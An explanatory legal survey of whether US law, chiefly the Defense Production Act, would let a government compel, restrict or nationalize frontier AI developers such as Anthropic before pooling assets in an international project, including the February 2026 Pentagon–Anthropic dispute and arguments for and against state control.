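# Domestic legal powers to compel, seize or nationalize AI developers before an international project

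## What it would mean for a state to take control of an AI developer

Governments can make private companies serve public ends by ordering them to supply something, forbidding them to sell something, taking over their property in an emergency, or transferring the whole business into public ownership. Most of these powers developed in connection with land, railways, ships, coal and steel. Researchers and officials have recently begun to ask how far they would apply to an AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual Western examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one.

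Part of the interest in state control comes from plans for an international AI project, often modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. These plans involve pooling, which means placing the AI assets of several states under one jointly governed project. But states own very few of those assets. A frontier training run, the process that produces a new leading model, needs chips, talent, data and energy, and a few large companies hold almost all of this, according to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. These companies are also concentrated in the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%. A government with no leading developer on its territory has little to seize, so US law matters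 more here than any other state's.

### Why national control would come first

A state might need control of its AI developers before joining an international project for two reasons. One is supply, since a government cannot contribute models and chips that belong to somebody else. The other is exclusivity, since many of these plans are meant to end the race between companies, and a government that signs such an agreement has to be able to stop its own companies from racing.

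*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strongest form of exclusivity. The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and signatory states would require cloud companies to block any outside training run above a set size. Its first experiments would use the largest existing models, which belong to companies, so it too would need a way to obtain them. The paper expressly leaves aside the legislation that the plan would require.

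*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a US national project that could begin with the government nationalizing existing developers, building its own laboratory, or forming a partnership with industry. Barnett and Scher regard this scenario as dangerous and would prefer an international halt. To succeed, the project would probably have to absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones. National control would come first, and the decision to keep the project American or include other countries would come later. The paper lists the legal route to national control as an open research question.

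Belfield's own proposal is a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. It starts with a pilot and only later "folds in" the remaining private projects. Chip makers would sell their best chips preferentially, and eventually perhaps exclusively, to the partnership. Belfield thinks outright nationalization is very unlikely, because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars and taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition.

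Other plans would require much weaker legal powers. Under Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), member states would ban large training runs outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing companies and own what they produce for it. States would need the power to ban training runs, but not the power to seize companies. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI sketches a joint US-Chinese laboratory that would attract researchers with the highest pay in the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has outlined an arrangement in which foreign governments buy shares in a single AI company. Pooling therefore requires prior seizure only if the project needs what the companies already have and the companies will not sell it or work under contract.

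### What there is to take

An AI developer is made up of quite different things, and a legal power that works well on one may be useless on another.

| Asset | Can officials physically take it? | Can they copy it? | Can it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only the drives that hold them | Yes, in hours | A copy can go abroad |
| Code and training data | Only the drives that hold them | Yes, though large data sets take longer | A copy can go abroad |
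| Chips and data centres | Yes | No | Not quickly |
| Cloud contracts | No, a contract changes hands on paper | No | The cloud company may have a right to end them |
| Patents | No, title passes on paper | Anyone can already read them | No |
| Trade secrets | Only the documents that record them | The written part | Yes, in employees' heads |
| Staff | No | No | Yes |

The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Brundage calls them "just a list of numbers" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Unlike the owner of a seized steel mill, a company whose weights the government copies still has the original and can go on selling access to it. A copy is enough for a project that only wants a capable model. But if the project is supposed to be the only developer in the world, the state also has to stop the company from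 using its own copy.

Chips and buildings are the easiest things to take, but they often belong to a different company. Many developers train their models on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. An order against the developer alone would not give the government control of those computers, so it would need a second order against their owner. Domestic officials also have no authority to enter data centres abroad.

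A patent gives an inventor the right to exclude others from using an invention for a limited time in return for disclosing it publicly, so a government that wants to use a patented method needs legal permission but not access to secret files. Developers usually hold model weights and training methods as trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects because the owner keeps it secret. Some of that information is in files, and the rest is know-how, the practical skill of people and teams. Staff can resign, and the state would find it hard to outbid their other offers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap that covers most federal workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. If the researchers left, the state could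 still use the seized weights, but it might not be able to train the next model.

### Compelling, restricting, acquiring

People often use "nationalization" for any strong form of state control. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum that begins with much milder measures. For legal purposes, it helps to sort these measures by what they do to the company.

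A power to *compel* lets the state make a company do something while leaving it in private hands. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for steering industry towards national defence, to require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters.

A power to *restrict* lets a state stop a company from doing something. In June 2026, for example, the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. Anthropic kept the model, the staff and the computers, but lost the freedom to offer the model during that time.

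A power to *acquire* lets the state obtain property. The US government's stake in the chip maker Intel is a mild case, because Intel agreed to it. Acquisition can also be compulsory, through requisition or nationalization. In requisition, the government takes property or its use, usually in an emergency and for a limited time. Nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets into state ownership by law.

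These categories can overlap in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and also control the distribution of scarce materials and facilities. A president who directed enough computing power to a government project would in effect ban large training runs everywhere else. The result might look much like nationalization, even though no company would change hands. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The category still matters because a court will ask different questions about an order to deliver, a ban and a transfer of title.

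### How a court challenge would run

Suppose a US agency orders a developer to deliver a copy of its newest weights to a national project by Friday. The company refuses and sues in federal district court. The judge must decide three questions.

**Does a statute grant the power?** An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, and a president who acts without Congress must find the authority in the Constitution itself. The argument therefore begins with the wording of a particular statute. The Mercatus Center notes that the president's authority under the Defense Production Act depends on how one defines "national defense". The government would argue that a frontier model obviously bears on national defense. The company would reply that Congress wrote the statute to speed up deliveries of goods, not to make a company hand over its most valuable secret.

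Under the major questions doctrine, the government needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of vast economic or political significance, and a merely plausible reading of a statute is not enough. Ordinarily, courts look for the best reading of a statute, and broad words can grant broad powers. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that a general clause of the Clean Air Act did not let the environmental agency push electricity generation away from coal across the whole country. A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, it held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not extend to cancelling some $430 billion of debt. In both cases the government had claimed a very large power under an old or modest provision, and using a 1950 statute to take over an AI developer would look similar. New legislation would address this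 problem. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* mentions as one option a law that explicitly permits the federal government to consolidate computing power, though Marsh is wary of the idea because it could feed a race with China.

Judicial deference on national security, by contrast, favors the government. Judges tend to accept the executive branch's assessment of a threat because they know they lack its intelligence reports and military expertise. Courts have not settled how this deference fits with the major questions doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled six to three that a 1977 emergency-powers statute did not authorize the president's tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only two other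 justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. A developer could take some comfort from the outcome but could not count on five votes for the doctrine in a security case.

Even a statute that clearly gives the government power over an AI developer must respect constitutional rights. Some rights forbid an act altogether. For instance, a developer might argue that an order to retrain a model compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. Other rights allow the act but require compensation. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, so a company that proves a taking is usually entitled to money rather than a court order stopping the government.

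A court can issue an injunction, which is an order that stops or requires an act, or it can award the company money afterwards. To get a preliminary injunction, before any trial, the company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an injunction. Courts can defer to the government at this stage too. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the case that set out this test, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training largely because it accepted the officers' view of what the training required.

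The remedy depends heavily on whether a statute authorizes the government's action. If none does, the officials are acting unlawfully and a judge can order them to stop. If one does and the developer's only complaint is about payment, a court normally won't grant an injunction. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts have no basis to block a taking as long as the owner can sue for compensation. Developers would therefore fight hardest over the statute, because winning on that point can let them keep their model weights, while winning only on the Fifth Amendment gets them compensation, perhaps years later.

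### Hours against weeks

A late injunction is still useful for most kinds of property. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the companies got them back after the Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2. Eight weeks is very fast for a case of that size, but an AI model could be copied within hours. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It could be copied in about four and a half hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, or in less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit connection.

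A judge who ruled for the developer two months later could order officials to delete their copies of the weights, but it would be hard to check that they had deleted every one. The order would also do little about what the project's engineers had learned from the model in the meantime, and it might not bind a foreign partner that had already received the weights. For model weights, the decision on a temporary restraining order therefore matters most. A judge would make it in the first day or two, with thin evidence and a government lawyer warning of a threat to national security.

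Whether the company gets that hearing in time depends on how the government acts. If the government orders it to hand over the weights by a deadline, the company still holds them until it complies, so it can refuse, risk penalties and go to court first. If federal agents arrive at the data centre without notice and are able to unlock the files, the company's lawyers have only about as long as the copying takes to ask a court to intervene.

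## The main views on whether the law allows it

Lawyers would disagree about who should win if the order to deliver the weights by Friday reached a judge. Other writers think the case would matter less than it seems, some because they expect the government to get most of what it wants without going to court, and others because they doubt that a developer's value lies in its weights.

### Existing statutes already give the president control

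The Pentagon took this position in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the department's terms. The argument starts from the Act's text, which lets the president require any company capable of the work to accept and perform contracts that the president considers necessary for national defence. The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president sees fit for national defence. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, calls the language of this allocation power "broad, if not breathtaking".

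On this reading, the Defense Production Act can cover AI even though its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. A model that customers reach over the internet is a service, a data centre is a facility, and Congress left the conditions to the president. Congress has also renewed the act more than fifty times and extended it to critical technologies, and Baker concludes that it applies to AI. President Biden's 2023 reporting order also supports the government's case, although it used only the act's information-gathering provisions and is no longer in force. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that this precedent would make it harder for a company to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

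Rozenshtein compares the Defense Production Act with the law behind the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because the government was relying on a gap-filling procedural statute for a power that Congress had chosen not to give. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, expressly grants a power to compel.

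The same power might reach the hardware. Baker suggests that in a crisis the government could give its own needs priority in cloud computing, and the Roosevelt Institute's *Priorities and Allocations* (2022) describes the act's allocation provisions as "virtually unrestricted" for distributing capital equipment in private markets. The one explicit limit is that before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise. Presidents Trump and Biden both made these findings for pandemic supplies, so the limit is not very demanding.

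Refusing an order under the act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. If the order were for model weights, the government could have its copy before the judge ruled.

The main weakness of this position is that the government has rarely used the allocation power. It rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but Baker found almost no later use apart from designating aircraft for a reserve fleet, so no court has had to say what "conditions" or "extent" mean. Rozenshtein thinks the wording tends to favour the government if it wants an existing model without the seller's usage limits. The government's case would be weaker if it ordered the company to retrain the model, because that looks more like demanding a new product.

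### Congress would have to authorize a takeover, and pay for it

Baker also makes much of the case for a narrower reading. Federal emergency agencies have taken the view that a company must accept orders even for things it does not ordinarily make. Baker replies that if Congress meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's own rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer that sells access to its model, but never the weights, could argue that the weights are such an item. The major questions doctrine would further weaken the government's case, since the act does not mention taking over a company.

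The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress has since repealed that title and three of the other six. A developer's lawyers would argue that a president cannot use the word "allocate" to recover a power that Congress took away. The Mercatus Center makes a related complaint that Biden's order covered concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, while the act exists to secure the nation's defence.

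Rozenshtein also argues that neither the Pentagon nor a company should set the substantive rules for military AI through a Cold War production statute. In Rozenshtein's view, the Anthropic dispute arose because Congress had not set those rules itself. Baker likewise wants Congress to amend the act before a crisis, so that officials don't have to find out what it means through litigation during one.

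Congress could still authorize a takeover through eminent domain, the power to take property in exchange for payment, which covers shares and buildings as well as land. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and describes the bill as an early sign of contingency planning.

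The government would find it harder to avoid paying the owners. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that even Congress cannot confiscate stock by calling it a tax. Otherwise, the post reasons, the government could take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. The practical obstacle would therefore be the price, which Belfield put in the trillions of dollars for the leading companies.

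### Control can come by degrees

A government that can get what it needs from a private company has little reason to buy or seize it. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predict that the US government will gradually increase its control over AI developers as its security concerns grow, and take full ownership only as a last resort. They describe thirteen groups of measures, many with precedents in other industries. Officials could work permanently inside the companies, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. The government could also put its own representatives on company boards, as it did at the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, or require approval before large training runs.

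Cheng and Katzke illustrate this with invented scenarios. In one, set in 2029, the United States learns that China has moved ahead in autonomous weapons. It responds with security clearances for researchers, seats on company boards and permits for advanced chips, but the developers stay private. The government buys a company outright only in a scenario where an AI system can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. In a later exchange with readers of *Soft Nationalization*, they added that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

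The government could get part of what it wants from AI developers by threatening to compel them. Baker says that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result by consultation. Baker's example is vaccine production under Biden, where the government secured most of what it wanted without invoking its broadest powers. Rozenshtein applies this to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, arguing that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Legal uncertainty might even help the Pentagon, since a company that cannot predict the outcome has more reason to settle. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

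The Cairo Review considers soft nationalization "already underway" and expects it to move from reporting and model evaluations to government permission for some releases, and then to classified work and priority access to chips and power. A June 2026 executive order rejected a licensing system and set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, but some AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, regards the result as licensing in practice and notes that the administration had still not published the framework in October. Government ownership can also grow gradually. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government holds shares and describes the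 holdings as bids for control.

Leverage does not always get the government what it wants, though. Anthropic did not give in to the February threat, and the government responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of specified government work. The designation punished the company but did not give the Pentagon the model on the Pentagon's terms. An international project raises a further problem, because early access to a model or a veto over its release does not obviously include a right to give the weights to other countries. Conner leaves open whether the unpublished framework would even allow companies to share models with foreign governments.

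### A government could win and still gain little

Hallard (2026) concedes most of the legal argument at the start of *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, assuming that a government can rewrite the law, invoke emergency powers or use eminent domain when the stakes are high enough. Hallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, focuses on what would be left of such a company after it was nationalized.

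According to Hallard, an AI developer has no known recipe, unlike a steel mill, and depends on a small number of researchers whose judgement nobody has fully written down. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so these people can move to a rival. Many are already rich, and many chose their employer for its mission. Hallard's best evidence is Meta, which hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but, at the time of writing, had not caught up with the leading American companies.

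Hallard then imagines the Anthropic dispute escalating. The government first wins unrestricted access to an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within three months. It demands the newest model, but that model refuses some military tasks. After a legal fight, the company has to train a version without the refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual because employees have stopped staying late, and three or four important researchers leave. Investors start to price in political risk, the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, and the government rescues it in return for board seats and more oversight. By the end, the state controls a developer that has fallen behind its competitors.

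This is a thought experiment, and Hallard says the specifics are invented. The Meta example is also weaker than it looks, because it shows that money alone may not assemble a good team, which is different from coercing an existing one. But The Cairo Review makes a similar point about China, where the state can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can but still has reason to fear that a nationalized developer would lose its best researchers.

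Losing the staff would matter less if the takeover were meant only to stop companies from racing. But Hallard expects frontier development to move to domestic rivals, foreign laboratories or open-source projects, and a government would have to restrain those too.

Hallard also suggests that the problem may shrink because developers are trying to automate their own research. A company with 200 irreplaceable researchers is much harder to coerce than one with 15 executives overseeing automated work, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. A government that waits might therefore get workable control without driving away the researchers whose departure would defeat the purpose of seizure now.

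### Whether states should do this at all

Adam Thierer makes the general case against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer objects to "soft" nationalization through equity stakes and profit-sharing as much as to outright ownership, because both have officials choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Thierer argues that an economy finds out which ideas work through competition, and would deal with the risks and wealth from AI through broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

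A second objection concerns who would hold the power. The Volokh Conspiracy asks progressive supporters of public ownership whether they want someone like President Trump to run the AI industry, and argues that a government monopoly would make a dangerous technology more dangerous. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, adds that the government is both an investor and a political actor, and that the risk of abuse grows as regulatory agencies lose their independence from the president. Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* asks Congress to reject ownership stakes and to clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers. The second request makes most sense if Cheng and Katzke are right that control can grow without a formal takeover.

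On the other side, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose public ownership if the companies fail financially. National laboratories would take over research under congressional oversight, and local or regional bodies would run the computing as a utility. They argue that public developers could be more transparent and would not have to serve advertisers or shareholders. Buying a failing company would also be far cheaper than taking a thriving one. But Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied staff leave, and if Hallard is right, those staff are the most valuable part of the companies.

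Some support for a public project comes from inside the industry. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "it might be better if building AGI [artificial general intelligence] were a government project". Altman was thinking aloud and did not offer to hand OpenAI over to the government.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners, who "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". Ackerman treats confiscation as a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or the owners have the final say, and proposes using the Defense Production Act. The moral argument does not depend on that statute, but the legal plan does, and the act is poorly suited to confiscation.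 Baker reads it as never requiring a company to accept a contract below fair market value. Even under the broad reading of the allocation power, Ackerman's plan would still have to overcome the Fifth Amendment.

### The questions that divide them

1. Does the Defense Production Act let the government demand a developer's weights, or only priority access to what the developer already sells?
2. If no statute reaches that far, could a president seize a company on constitutional authority alone?
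3. What would the government have to pay, and does copying the weights count as a taking when the company keeps the original?
4. Can the government make private AI research secret, and so stop a developer from publishing or selling its work without taking anything over?
5. How much control can Washington get through contracts, export controls and share purchases if a company refuses to cooperate?
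6. Would the United Kingdom's nationalization powers face fewer legal obstacles than those of the United States?
7. What do German, French and Dutch law allow, and on what terms?
8. Does the Chinese state need formal seizure at all, given its other means of directing companies?
9. Can a state capture know-how by taking the documents that describe it? The American seizure of German patents in the First World War is a test of this.
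10. Once a state has lawfully taken an AI developer's assets, may it hand them to an international body?

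## Whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to hand over its models

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and modelled many of its provisions on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Lawmakers wanted factories to switch quickly from civilian to military work, but they also wanted to preserve private enterprise as far as practicable. Three of the original seven titles survive. Title I lets the government give orders, Title III lets it encourage production with loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and a power to demand information. The government would rely mainly on Title I to obtain a developer's models.

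### What the president can order

Section 101 of the act grants the president priority and allocation powers in a single sentence, which has changed little since 1950, as the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* shows. The priority power lets agencies acting for the president place rated orders, which a supplier must accept and put ahead of its other work. These orders must support an approved defence or energy programme. The allocation power lets the president decide how to distribute materials, services and facilities.

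The clause on forced acceptance is part of the priority power and applies "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A developer could therefore argue that it only stops suppliers from avoiding priority orders by refusing them. The government would answer that the clause covers any person whom the president finds capable of the work, whatever that person normally sells. The clause also excludes employment contracts, so a president could make a company accept an order but could not use this power to assign its researchers to a state laboratory.

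The allocation power covered only materials and facilities until Congress added services in 1991. Under the earlier wording, the government would have had to describe online access to a model as a material or a facility.

The text of Section 101(b) requires the president to make findings of scarcity only when using the priority or allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as a condition for using Title I at all. Under the text, the president would not need the findings to order one developer to serve the Pentagon, but would probably need them to steer most of the country's new AI chips to a state project.

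Section 101(b) also refers only to materials, while the energy clause next to it refers to "materials, services, and facilities". The government could therefore argue that it needs no finding even to control access to AI models across the whole economy, if a court treats that access as a service.

Presidents have applied the scarcity test to food as well as pandemic medical supplies. President Trump made the required findings for meat and poultry in April 2020, and President Biden made them for infant-formula ingredients in May 2022, after a recall at one Michigan factory. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the definition of national defence. A developer could cite that history as a reason to limit the act's reach, but it mostly helps the government, because Congress kept renewing the act while presidents used it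 this way.

### Information and penalties

Title VII gives the president a separate power to demand information. Under the wording that FindLaw reproduces, the president can issue subpoenas, require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records, premises and property. President Biden's 2023 reporting order, Executive Order 14110, relied on this power. Developers had to report on their training runs, their safety-test results, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights. The order did not require them to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

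A government lawyer might go further and argue that weights are information, or property open to inspection. But the president may demand only what is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. Administering it includes studying the country's industrial capacity, so officials could examine a model to learn what it can do. If they copied the model to run it, they would be obtaining supplies, which Congress dealt with in Title I.

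The *Defense Production Act of 1950* set the penalty for wilfully disobeying a Title I order at a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine has not changed and is trivial for a leading developer, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court could be punished for contempt.

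### When a supplier may refuse

The Commerce Department's regulation on rated orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, lets a company refuse an order for reasons other than not supplying the item. It may refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or an order for an item that it makes only for its own use and has not sold to anyone in the previous two years. Model weights that a developer has never delivered to a customer closely fit the second description.

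The Commerce Department could remove these protections for a particular order, and the company would then have to argue from the act itself. Its chances of winning that argument have improved since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Judges would therefore give no special authority to the emergency agencies' view that the government can order products a company does not ordinarily make, or to a Commerce Department interpretation that favoured the company.

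### The requisition power that Congress let lapse

When Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, it put compulsory acquisition in a separate title, Title II. The president could requisition equipment, supplies, and the materials and facilities needed to make or operate them. He first had to find that national defence required the property, that the need was too urgent to wait or to use another source of supply, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. An owner who rejected the government's valuation received 75% of it promptly and had three years to sue for more. When the need ended, the former owner could generally buy the property back.

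Congress later widened the title to cover condemnation, the procedure the government usually uses to acquire land. It then let the whole title lapse on June 30, 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service testimony. Justia's copy of the 2012 federal code still lists the heading "Authority to requisition and condemn", with only the word "Repealed" beneath it. The U.S. Code (2023) has three subchapters for the act, none of which deals with requisition.

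A developer would infer that today's act contains no power to take ownership, and the inference is strong for companies, shares and buildings. If "allocate" had included seizure in 1950, Congress would have had little reason to write Title II as a separate title with its own findings and payment rules. A judge who read seizure into the word now would be giving the president the old power without its conditions. Congress also clearly chose which powers to keep, because on the day Title II lapsed it amended Title I to preserve priorities and allocations for defence production while generally ending them for the civilian market.

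The lapse of Title II is good evidence that the act cannot put a developer into state ownership, but weaker evidence that it cannot compel the sale of individual products. A company that fills a rated order sells its goods, and the government ends up owning them. Officials could describe an order for weights as the compulsory sale of one copy, which would leave the company with its original and its business. The act's definition of "materials" would help them, since it includes products and technical information ancillary to their use. To resist selling a copy, the developer would need a different argument, based on what it does and does not supply.

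### The ultimatum of February 24, 2026

The government came close to testing these questions in its dispute with Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its main model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

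On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face an order under the Defense Production Act. It was not clear what an order would require. Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. He wrote that the Pentagon might want the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or might want Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer resisted the uses they prohibited.

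Anthropic did not give in and received the supply-chain designation, and the dispute produced no ruling on the act. Rozenshtein had already noticed that the two threats were in tension. An order under the act would treat Anthropic's technology as something the country badly needs, while the designation treats it as a danger. The contradiction would embarrass the government in a later case but might not decide it, because the act lets the president judge what national defence requires.

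### Five demands, from the strongest footing to the weakest

Besides the two demands that Rozenshtein considered, a government building its own AI project, or preparing to contribute to an international one, could ask for faster service, computing hardware or the model weights. The table ranks five demands by how likely they are to survive a challenge under the act.

| Demand | Government's best argument | Company's best argument |
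|---|---|---|
| Priority access to a model already on sale | The priority power covers this directly | Very little |
| New AI chips for a state project | The allocation power covers materials | The scale goes beyond rationing |
| An existing model without usage restrictions | The president sets the conditions of an allocation | The restrictions are part of the product |
| A retrained model | "Services" include development work | This is a new product, and the order compels speech |
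| The model weights | A copy is a product like any other | The company does not sell weights, and Title II has lapsed |

Priority access is the easiest case. A rated order would put the government's requests ahead of those from other customers of the same service. Agencies regularly use the priority power for defence procurement, including software and IT services. If the developer were short of computing power, its commercial customers would have to wait, as Congress intended. A state project would get reliable use of a good model this way, but it could not modify or copy it.

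New chips come next because, like the copper and aluminium that the government rationed during the Korean War, they are scarce physical goods that their makers already sell. The president would probably have to make the section 101(b) findings, since chips sent to the project would come out of the civilian market, but that should not be difficult after the infant-formula case.

Chips already in a developer's data centre are a harder case. Title II of the 1950 act let the president requisition property "or the use thereof", and it expressly covered facilities. That suggests Congress did not expect officials to take over a working plant simply by "allocating" it. Taking enough chips to end private training would also close down an industry, and a court might well want clearer words from Congress before allowing that.

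The legal arguments are more evenly balanced for an order for an existing model without usage restrictions. The government would argue that the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of what it sells, and that because it does not offer anyone an unrestricted Claude, the Pentagon would be ordering a product that does not exist. Anthropic could also invoke the Commerce Department's rule on established terms of sale, unless the department had set that rule aside.

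Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the wording leans towards the government, which seems right for a restriction that exists only in a contract. The company's position would be stronger if it applied the same restriction to every customer and built its service around it, for example by monitoring for forbidden uses, and weaker if it had already waived the restriction for someone else.

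An order to retrain the model would require something further from what Anthropic already sells. The company would have to decide how to change the model's behaviour, carry out the training and test the result, and it would end up with a model it had chosen not to make. Officials could argue that this work is covered because the act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, but Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept that argument once they considered the major questions doctrine.

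### Apple and the First Amendment

The closest comparison is the FBI's attempts to make Apple help unlock iPhones, which relied on the All Writs Act, a gap-filling statute. A magistrate judge in New York found the Act insufficient, but one in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, which would have required Apple to write new software. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the government could compel a company to write code.

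Both sides could use this history in a case about retraining. The government would rely on the Defense Production Act's express power to compel. The developer would argue that Apple faced the same basic demand, to build something at odds with its own product, and that a judge should look for specific permission before allowing it. The comparison is helpful background but is not enough to win the case, because the court would also have to accept that the act does not already give that permission.

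A developer would also have a claim under the First Amendment. Training involves choices about what a model will say and what it will refuse. If those are editorial choices, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends.

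The government could answer that it is buying a tool for its own use and that nobody would mistake the output of a military system for Anthropic's opinions. This argument is good for a model that analyses satellite images inside the Pentagon, but less convincing if the order makes the company change the version it offers to the public. A court could also avoid the constitutional question by holding that the act does not authorize forced retraining.

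### Why weights come last

An order to hand over model weights would avoid most of the speech problem, because nobody at the company would have to write or train anything. Government engineers could retrain the model themselves. This makes the order more useful to the government than an order to retrain, and a court should be more careful about it for the same reason. With one copy, officials could remove every usage restriction and run as many instances as their computers allowed. They would then have little need for priority access or changes to contract terms.

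The developer's best argument is still that it does not supply weights. The lapse of Title II, which covered requisition, would strengthen this argument, because an order to surrender a company's most valuable asset looks much more like requisition than like putting the government ahead of other customers. The weights of a leading closed model also have no ordinary market price, which suggests that officials are not just buying something that is for sale.

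The order of the last two demands could change with the facts. A developer that had already installed its model on a customer's own servers would struggle to argue that it never supplies weights. The government could then ask for the same arrangement on the same terms, and its case for that might be stronger than its case for retraining. Developers who want to keep this defence therefore have a legal as well as a security reason to keep weights on machines they control.

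### An act with an expiry date

As of early December 2026, the act was due to expire on December 11. H.R. 6500 had moved the expiry date from September 30, in text that the House accepted on September 1 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the bill the next day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

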